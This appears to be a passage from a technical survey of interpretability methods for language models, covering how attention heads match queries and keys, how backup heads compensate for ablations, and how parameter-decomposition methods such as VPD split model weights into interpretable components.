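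Regions can be less efficient than SAEs at representing combinations of concepts, because an MFA assigns an activation mainly to one region, while an SAE describes it as a sum of many concepts. If activations combined seven weekdays with ten topics, an SAE could use 17 entries, while an MFA might need a centroid for each of the 70 combinations. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result. When a dictionary treats its entries as points and rebuilds activations by averaging them, the points cover the combinations and can't separate the curves that produced them. An MFA's local directions can carry some of what the centroids leave out, but each region has only ten. When Bhalla and colleagues trained an MFA on layer 19 of Llama, it explained about 55% of the variance, compared with about 85% for most of their SAEs.

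## Attention patterns and the matches that produce them

Directions, subspaces, curves and regions describe what an activation contains. Attention heads move that content between token positions. Changing which positions a head takes information from can change the model's answer, even if every activation at the earlier positions stays the same. Attention therefore mediates the answer by routing content, and researchers need different interventions to test it.

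For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, a head computes the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i^\top\,\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the residual stream vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. A softmax then converts position $i$'s scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

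$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the head's attention pattern, and $\mathbf{o}_i$ is its output. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies, while $\Omega$ determines where it copies from. A query-key interaction is a match between information at two positions that contributes to their score, and one score can be the sum of several such matches.

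### Four ways to patch a head

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a hypothetical attention head copies a name to the last token. Two matches set its attention scores. The position match adds 2 to the score of the name position in the opening clause that doesn't hold the repeated name, which here is the first. The name match subtracts 1 from the score of the repeated name, John. Mary scores 2 and John scores −1, so Mary gets 95% of the attention if we ignore all other tokens.

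We can patch this head from two source prompts. One has new names in the same order: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". The other swaps the order: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". The table shows which name the head mostly copies after each patch and how much of the attention that name gets.

| What we copy from the source | New names | Swapped order |
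|---|---|---|
| The head's output | Alice (95%) | Mary (95%) |
| Its attention pattern | Mary (95%) | John (95%) |
| The query at the last token | Mary (88%) | John (73%) |
| The keys at the two names | Mary (88%) | Mary (73%) |
| The query's part in the position match | Mary (95%) | John (73%) |
| The query's part in the name match | Mary (88%) | Mary (95%) |

When the source prompt swaps the order of the names, patching the head's output has no effect, because the head copied Mary in both runs. Patching its attention pattern reverses the result, because attention to the second name now lands on John. When the source prompt uses new names instead, patching the output changes the result and patching the pattern has no effect. A researcher could therefore conclude that this head matters or that it doesn't, depending on the patch and the source prompt.

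Patching the query or the keys narrows down where a change in the attention pattern came from. With the swapped order, copying the query moves most of the attention to John, while copying the keys doesn't. Only the last two rows show which information in the query was responsible. Patching a single interaction, as in those rows, requires a way to split the attention score into parts.

### What a pattern leaves out

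An attention pattern shows only which positions a head attended to, and the token at a position can be a poor guide to what the head matched. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and the later head's score depended on those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

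They had already found that this head tends to attend between a place and something that doesn't belong with it. In 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. But this rule describes only part of what the head does with places in ordinary text.

Methods that trace whole circuits often don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate their outputs using sparse features. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, whose edges give the effect of one feature on another. To make these effects linear, they froze every attention pattern at its value on that prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions, but not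 why it moved.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show the more interesting step, how the model picked out "Sally" among the earlier tokens, because the attention patterns are frozen. They wrote that in many such cases their graphs were "essentially useless".

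### Matching features in pairs

Anthropic's follow-up came four months later. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues wrote the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, a bias and a reconstruction error. Because the score is a product of two such sums, it can be multiplied out into one term for every pair of parts:

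$$\mathbf{x}_i^\top\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_j = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\;\mathbf{f}_a^\top\,\Omega\,\mathbf{f}_b + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

where $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the strengths of features $a$ and $b$ at the two positions. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so they could inspect the heads that mattered.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads combined a match that favoured any name with one that favoured names of aunts and uncles. To test the second match, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their keys. The content available for copying stayed the same, yet the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

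In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the same heads used two matches at once. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little. A single query direction and a single key direction couldn't produce that result, so a match can need several dimensions.

The clearest evidence that attention can determine a model's answer comes from asking a model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another group did when it didn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this. On the yellow prompt, they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in both groups' queries. The first group then attended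 less to "banana" and the second group more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The features at "banana" differed too little between the prompts with the right and wrong colours to explain the different answers, so freezing the attention patterns would have hidden the step that determined the answer.

This method inherits the SAE's errors and its choice of features. It also explains individual scores, but the attention pattern depends on the differences between scores. For example, a part of the query that adds 5 to every position's score looks important in a list of terms, but it doesn't affect the pattern because the softmax cancels it.

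### Contrastive covariances

A second approach avoids SAEs by comparing keys that match a query with keys that don't. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature chosen in advance, such as the category of a word. They collect many queries, each with a key that shares the feature and a key that doesn't, and hold everything else as equal as possible. They then compute

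$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\,\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\,\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates, and each coordinate is 1 or −1 at random. To isolate the first coordinate, we make it equal in the matching pairs and opposite in the others, and leave the second random. The average outer product of query and key is $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ over the matching pairs and $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ over the others. The second coordinate averages out, so the difference, $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, contains only the first.

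In real heads the feature won't lie along a coordinate, so Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD) to write $\Delta C$ as a sum of simple parts. Each part pairs one direction in query space with one in key space and has a strength, called a singular value. To estimate how many dimensions the feature has, they count the parts needed to capture 99% of $\Delta C$, measured by squared singular values.

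They first tested this on single heads trained to find the right item among 16, using two hidden variables. When the head had more dimensions than the two variables needed combined, the method recovered the size of each. Swapping the keys' positions in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from the original item to the chosen one, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the head was too small, it stored the variables in overlapping dimensions and the method no longer recovered their sizes.

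They then studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They used one dimension for each of five categories, such as fruits and animals. Swapping keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention, though not all of it, from an item in one category to an item in another, such as from a fruit to an animal.

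A harder test used prompts that described nine objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question about which box held the jam. A head can find the box through the order in which the object-box pairs appeared or through the word "jam". Lee and colleagues found two or three dimensions for order and nine or ten for the word. Swapping either part moved some attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Because an attention score is linear in the query, they could also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to the word and a remainder. In one example, the order part favoured the wrong box, which might not have been visible in the final attention pattern.

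These swaps show that the subspaces control attention. Lee and colleagues measured the shift in attention, not the model's answer, so the experiments don't establish how much each match matters for the behaviour. Someone must also name the feature before using the method. Such matches are one step in longer learned procedures such as lookbacks, in which a model uses a stored reference to fetch information from earlier in the text.

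### Matches from the weights

SVD can also split the matrix $\Omega$ directly, without any list of features. If its parts have strengths $\sigma_k$, query directions $\mathbf{u}_k$ and key directions $\mathbf{v}_k$, the score before scaling is

$$\mathbf{x}_i^\top\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\mathbf{x}_i^\top\mathbf{u}_k)\,(\mathbf{v}_k^\top\mathbf{x}_j)$$

A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use them in a tracing method called ACC++, which works as follows:

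1. Pick a head and two tokens it attends between.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the tokens into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the token's embedding.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.
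5. Do the same for the other token, then repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

Ranking by the weight after the softmax accounts for competition between positions, so it excludes signals that raise every score equally. This ranking and the narrower candidates made the circuits much smaller than those of the method's predecessor, ACC. On sentences like the Mary and John one, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. Most signals used only one singular direction.

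A language model described each signal based on the token pairs where the signal was strongest, and a second step tested whether the description fitted those pairs better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can beat chance.

Their most useful finding is that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name whether it comes first or second, but receives very different signals in each case. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes the same feature at "to", and the two match. When the right name comes first, as in the apple sentence, the signals represent more general features of sentence structure. The matches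 therefore suggest two mechanisms that would look like one in a list of important heads. Pythia's circuits varied more with the sentence's wording than with name order.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model, but its threshold is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't trace what made an MLP produce a signal. The removals in step 4 are also calculations about one head's attention, but Franco and colleagues separately deleted some of the signals while the model ran, which often affected the model's preference for the right name.

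### When singular directions match features

SVD always produces directions at right angles to one another, but a model's features may not be arranged that way, so the two may not match. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, compared them in a small model whose features were known. They trained the model to represent many features in a limited space while a head learned to attend when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's strongest pair of singular directions lined up with those two features.

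They also proved when this should happen. If the head should respond to one pair of features only, the query direction is proportional to

$$(XX^\top)^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}_1$$

where $\mathbf{x}_1$ is the relevant query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can appear in the query. The same holds for keys. If the features spread evenly in all directions, the matrix has no effect on direction and the match is exact.

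For example, suppose the only two features are $(1, 0)$, which matters, and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't. The formula gives the direction $(1, -1)$, which is 45° away from the feature that matters. This direction is right for *detecting* that feature because it is perpendicular to the other one, but the model writes the feature along $(1, 0)$. An experimenter who used the detecting direction to add the feature would therefore add the wrong vector.

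In the toy model, training reduced this problem by making the relevant features orthogonal to the other features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs that the head had to match lined up with singular directions. The pairs all had different target strengths, which helps because when two singular values are equal, SVD does not uniquely determine the corresponding directions.

In real models, the researchers instead tested whether a few of the many terms make up most of a score, as they should if singular directions match features. They found this in GPT-2 and Pythia. The result supports using singular directions as candidates, though a score could also be concentrated in a few terms that each mix several features. Each signal still has to be tested with its own intervention.

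### Training a model to attend less

All these methods are difficult to use when many heads and positions each contribute a little. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead. They gave every possible connection between two tokens a binary gate whose probability of being open depends on the query and key. They then trained the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its prediction loss at or below a target.

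The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. The sparse GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, and the sparse OLMo-7B used 0.44%. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 heads in the original model.

Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the attribution along an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads, so the gain comes mainly from each head connecting fewer positions. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original.

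These are explanations of the sparse model. Two models with similar loss predict about equally well but may compute their predictions differently. In Draye and colleagues' introductory example, two small models both add two-digit numbers correctly, but one spreads its attention over all positions while the other uses a simple pattern that fetches the matching digits. Further training could have replaced the original GPT-2's mechanism or concentrated in one head a task that several heads had shared.

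A sparse model can still suggest hypotheses about the original. Researchers could find a match in the sparse version, patch the same match in the original and compare the effects. Without that step, the case for the method is strongest when the sparse model itself is deployed, because the explanation then applies to the model people use. OLMo-7B largely kept its benchmark performance, which makes deployment more plausible.

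### One behaviour in several heads

A head is a convenient unit because it is part of the architecture, but it need not have only one job. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that has three jobs. It attends between line breaks, between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and between the parts of long words. Attending between line breaks helps track line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs. Because a head can write in a different direction for each job, later layers can distinguish the jobs from its output, which isn't possible with a single neuron that writes in only one direction.

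Conversely, one function may be spread over several heads, so that no single head makes sense alone. Anthropic researchers call this attention superposition. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reported early experiments on it in 2025, partly motivated by a toy model. By May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example in a real language model. Showing that many heads contribute to a behaviour isn't enough to confirm superposition, because each head may do a part that is understandable alone.

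If such cases exist, splitting each head's $\Omega$ separately could be misleading, since the meaningful match would be in the heads' combined effect. Using components of the weights that span several heads might address this. Some matches may also have no simple parts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions and found that it more broadly matches content the model has marked as relevant with places where the model is about to produce such content. The head's activations formed one continuous cloud, and the researchers suspect that it does a single job that needs many dimensions.

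### Heads that compensate

When other heads compensate for an intervention, a behaviour looks more spread out than it is. For the "Aunt Sally" test, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Part of the original intervention had evidently served to overcome the other heads' responses to it.

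*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this response after removing a layer of attention heads and finding that a later layer seemed to take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other components have made up 0.3.

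The Mary and John task has an extreme case. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing all three changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Their method looks for backups by comparing each head's effect before and after the main heads are gone:

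$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

where $S$ is the set of main heads and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output distribution. They proved that no measurement of individual heads in the intact model can always find a backup, because a fully dormant one can look exactly like a head with no role at all.

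Their score ranked a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. The high figure is partly expected, because researchers first identified these backups by removing the same three heads. But removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. With the main heads removed, freezing the outputs of the high-scoring heads at their normal values also sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

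The word "backup" suggests a head that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation comes from a fixed relationship that is already present in the normal run. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal, with 1 as its normal value, 0 as a neutral midpoint and −1 as the value from the opposite prompt. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

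$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later component opposes the signal, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose a head contributes 3 and a later component responds with −1, for a total of 2. Removing the head's signal takes both contributions to zero, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. This looks like repair, although no component has become active to compensate.

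On true-or-false statements in four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. On the true-or-false task, lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a straight line.

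The two accounts can describe the same head. A head with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes nothing in the normal run and 1 when the signal is removed, so it is dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense and also follows Ahmad and colleagues' line. On either account, freezing the other heads measures a head's direct contribution, while letting them respond measures how much the whole model depends on it.

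## Components of the weights

Patching copies an activation from one run into another, but the weights are the same in every run, so copying a weight across changes nothing. Every weight therefore has an indirect effect of zero by definition, even though the weights determine the whole computation.

To explain a model through its weights, researchers look at whether the model needs a given part of its weights on a given input, which varies from input to input. For example, a part that helps to close brackets in computer code should be removable while the model processes a recipe. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parameter components that add up to the original weights, and searches for a split in which the model needs only a few components on any one input. Researchers test whether the model needs a component by removing it while the model runs.

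### Whether part of a weight matrix can be a mediator

The simplest part of a weight matrix $W$ is a rank-one matrix $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$, which consists of two vectors multiplied together. When $W$ multiplies an activation $\mathbf{h}$, this part contributes

$$\mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h})$$

The number $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}$ measures how far the activation extends along $\mathbf{v}$, and the part adds that multiple of $\mathbf{u}$ to the output. Removing the part at one token position has the same effect as setting this number to zero there. The number is an ordinary mediator, since it changes with the input and an experimenter can patch it. It affects the output through the weights, which are fixed.

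Removing the part and patching the number still test different things. If the number is 2 on both "The key" and "The keys", and removing the part lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, then the model depends on the part. But patching shows no indirect effect, because the copied value equals the old one. If the number is instead 2 on "The key" and −1 on "The keys", the part may carry the entire difference between the prompts, even though the model may depend on it equally for both. How much the model depends on a component is therefore different from the component's indirect effect. A component can count as a mediator in the loose sense that changing it changes the output, but Pearl's definition compares two inputs, and removal uses only one.

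*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that removing a component can understate its role because later components compensate, while patching can overstate it. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, call ablations "not truly causal" because they depend on interactions within the model.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

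Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. Each APD component covers all of a network's weights, so it takes as much memory as the network itself. On each example, APD uses only the components with the highest attributions, which are estimates of their effect on the output. Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), whose components are rank-one matrices. SPD trains a second network to predict which components the model needs and checks the predictions by removing components at random. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models.

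The first method to decompose a full language model was adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) presented in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder, $W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top + \Delta$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A penalty keeps $\Delta$ small.
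2. Feed the model's activations to a second network, which predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token position. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. A value of 1 means that it has to stay. The remainder always has importance 0.
3. Give each subcomponent a strength $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1, and run the model with the weakened weights $\sum_c m_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta$. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g_c$ is 0, it can have any strength.
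4. Compare the output with the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce both the divergence and the importances. The original model stays fixed.

VPD sets some of the values $r_c$ at random, as in SPD, and uses gradient ascent to find others that damage the output most.

The sparsity loss sums $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and positions. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. This loss does not favor separating two unrelated jobs that fit into one rank-one matrix, so a second penalty adds $s\log_2(1+s)$ for each subcomponent with total importance $s$. This penalty is 666 for one subcomponent that matters on 100 tokens, but 567 in total for two that matter on 50 tokens each.

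Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a much weaker test. A decomposition could pass it by inventing one subcomponent per training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has importance 0 on every other text. Such a lookup table would not explain how the model works at all. It fails VPD's test because the test can leave subcomponents for other texts partly in place, where they disturb the output.

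### A failure that random removals miss

Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 in favor of the right answer. The second network assigns importance 0 to twenty subcomponents, ten of which each add 1 to the difference and ten of which each subtract 1. Their contributions cancel, so the difference is 5 whether all twenty are present or all are removed.

With random strengths between 0 and 1, the twenty contributions still mostly cancel. Their total has a standard deviation of about 1.3 and falls below −5, where the answer reverses, in fewer than one in 10,000 draws. Training on random removals would therefore almost never reveal a problem. Gradient ascent can find it by removing the ten positive subcomponents and keeping the ten negative ones. This brings the total to −10 and the logit difference to −5, so the model gives the wrong answer.

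The same example shows how this test can be too strict. If the twenty contributions were small interference from circuits unrelated to this input, a good explanation would leave them out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition with one set of damaging strengths for a whole batch of texts, so the search finds flaws that recur across inputs. They don't know how much robustness to require. Their own decomposition had a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still severely damage the output.

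### A small language model in 10,000 parts

They decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model that they had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 subcomponents had nonzero importance at each token position.

Keeping only those raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Bushnaq had raised a similar objection to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but in that case the drop in performance came from replacing activations at a single layer, while VPD replaces nearly the whole model.

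The main comparison was with transcoders, which learn to produce an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. A cross-layer transcoder, the kind used in Anthropic's attribution graphs, also contributes to the outputs of later MLPs. When trained in the usual way, both kinds degraded the model's output more than VPD did for the same number of active units. But transcoders usually learn to match each layer's activations, while VPD learns to match the model's final output, which is also what the comparison measured.

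When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared under matching conditions. The table shows the increase in loss when per-layer transcoders, or VPD's subcomponents, replaced all four MLPs. Each replacement received the original model's activations in one condition and activations containing the errors of earlier replacements in the other.

| Replacement | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
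|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that copied what its MLP does would work in both conditions. These transcoders had instead learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD is less accurate than the best transcoders but much more stable, and stability matters more for explaining the original model.

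VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost every extra unit. Splitting one mechanism into many narrow subcomponents doesn't help VPD, because the ones marked unimportant can remain in place and make the output too large.

Although the number of subcomponents is stable, the subcomponents themselves differ between training runs with different random starting points. The closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and 0.52 for $\mathbf{v}$, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, VPD's decompositions are no more unique than SAE dictionaries.

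### Attention spread over several heads

VPD treats the query matrices of all heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for the keys, so one subcomponent can span several heads. Attention scores then split into one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents, much as they do for pairs of SAE features.

In the model's second layer, one such pair produced attention to recent tokens in most of the six heads. Both subcomponents mattered on over 96% of tokens. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. This shows that several heads share one computation. It is better evidence of sharing than the spread of the weights alone, because VPD does not discourage a subcomponent from spanning heads. However, attention superposition would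 also require the layer to perform more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over.

Another query subcomponent has a high value $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}$ on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, because otherwise its query has no matching key. Its value may therefore be nearly the same in "she is" and "it is", even though its importance differs. Patching that value from one prompt to the other would then have little effect, because the prompts differ in the key.

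### Two circuits and an edit

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and optimised new importances for this one prediction. With adversarial removals, 150 subcomponents remained. The strongest route carries information about femaleness from "princess" through the first MLP and then the last attention layer to "lost". Removing that route's final subcomponent from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". A second route detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

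Without adversarial or random removals, the same procedure left only six subcomponents, almost exactly the ones on these two routes. Running those six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when gradient ascent selected which of the other subcomponents to leave in place, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The six can produce the answer, but they do not include the parts that normally suppress competing predictions.

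The six subcomponents for "The prince lost" were less specific to gender. When the model ran the princess prompt with only those six, it produced "his", which suggests that it predicts a male pronoun by default.

The second circuit predicts ">" after "< u , v" and has 158 subcomponents. Attention in the second layer carries information about the open bracket to "v", partly through the same pair that attends to recent tokens. The third layer uses this information to attend back to opening brackets and similar symbols. In the full model, removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When only the circuit's important subcomponents were running, removing the same outputs left the probability at about 1.

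This is a reason for caution about circuit research generally, because most studies switch off everything outside a circuit at once, including the tests that gave the neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement their near-perfect scores. However, the circuit found with the stricter test is large, with 150 subcomponents for one pronoun in a four-layer model, and the researchers interpreted only its main routes. Their circuit diagrams also show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them.

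The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output vector so that the model would predict "o", as in ":o". They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to the same matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They say they picked a favourable case, so the result shows only that an interpretable edit is possible.

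### Decomposing only what a task uses

The main obstacle to using VPD on larger models is the amount of compute it needs. The second network, which predicts the importances, has about 540 million weights, judging by its listed dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training took 400,000 steps, each with its own gradient ascent, and the sparsity penalty usually needs retuning for a new model.

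Decomposing a model on only a few inputs saves compute. Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small with two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the athlete-specific ones in the first MLP made the correct sport much less likely. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit removed the association only from athlete to sport.

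But with so few inputs, most directions in activation space never occur, so training leaves the subcomponents arbitrary along them. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) fix this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by also training on ordinary text. On the target inputs, a few subcomponents have to reproduce the output while gradient ascent removes the remainder $\Delta$. On other text, $\Delta$ stays fully in place, so it absorbs whatever the target task doesn't use, and the subcomponents learn to interfere as little as possible with everything else.

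They used this method to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, with a divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language they tried.

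They also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, using two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". After they removed the subcomponents specific to one line, the model could no longer complete that line, but its output on other text was almost unchanged. When ordinary text was left out of the training data, removing any subcomponent had heavy side effects. They then swapped the output vectors between subcomponents for the two lines, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They tried only two pairs of subcomponents, and both swaps worked. A successful swap is stronger evidence than a removal, because the subcomponents are not trained to work when swapped.

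When a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the sparsity penalty can make the method miss one of them, since either is enough to reproduce the output. In a toy model that Vigouroux and Sharkey built with such duplicates, the method missed many of the subcomponents. They also found preliminary evidence of missing duplicates in the CSS case. A missed backup mechanism would remain unnoticed in $\Delta$, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to erase a fact completely.

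The choice of target also affects how finely the method divides the weights. In the four-layer model, the method used 77 subcomponents for the two Python lines, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same inputs. Subcomponents that are always active together on the target can merge into one.

### Linking weights to sparse features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reduce the cost in another way. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), checks each subcomponent at the output of its own matrix instead of at the end of the model. It learns a set of sparse features that rebuild the residual stream, much as an SAE does, and uses each feature as the switch for one subcomponent:

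$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[s_c > 0]\;\mathbf{u}_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c^\top\mathbf{h})$$

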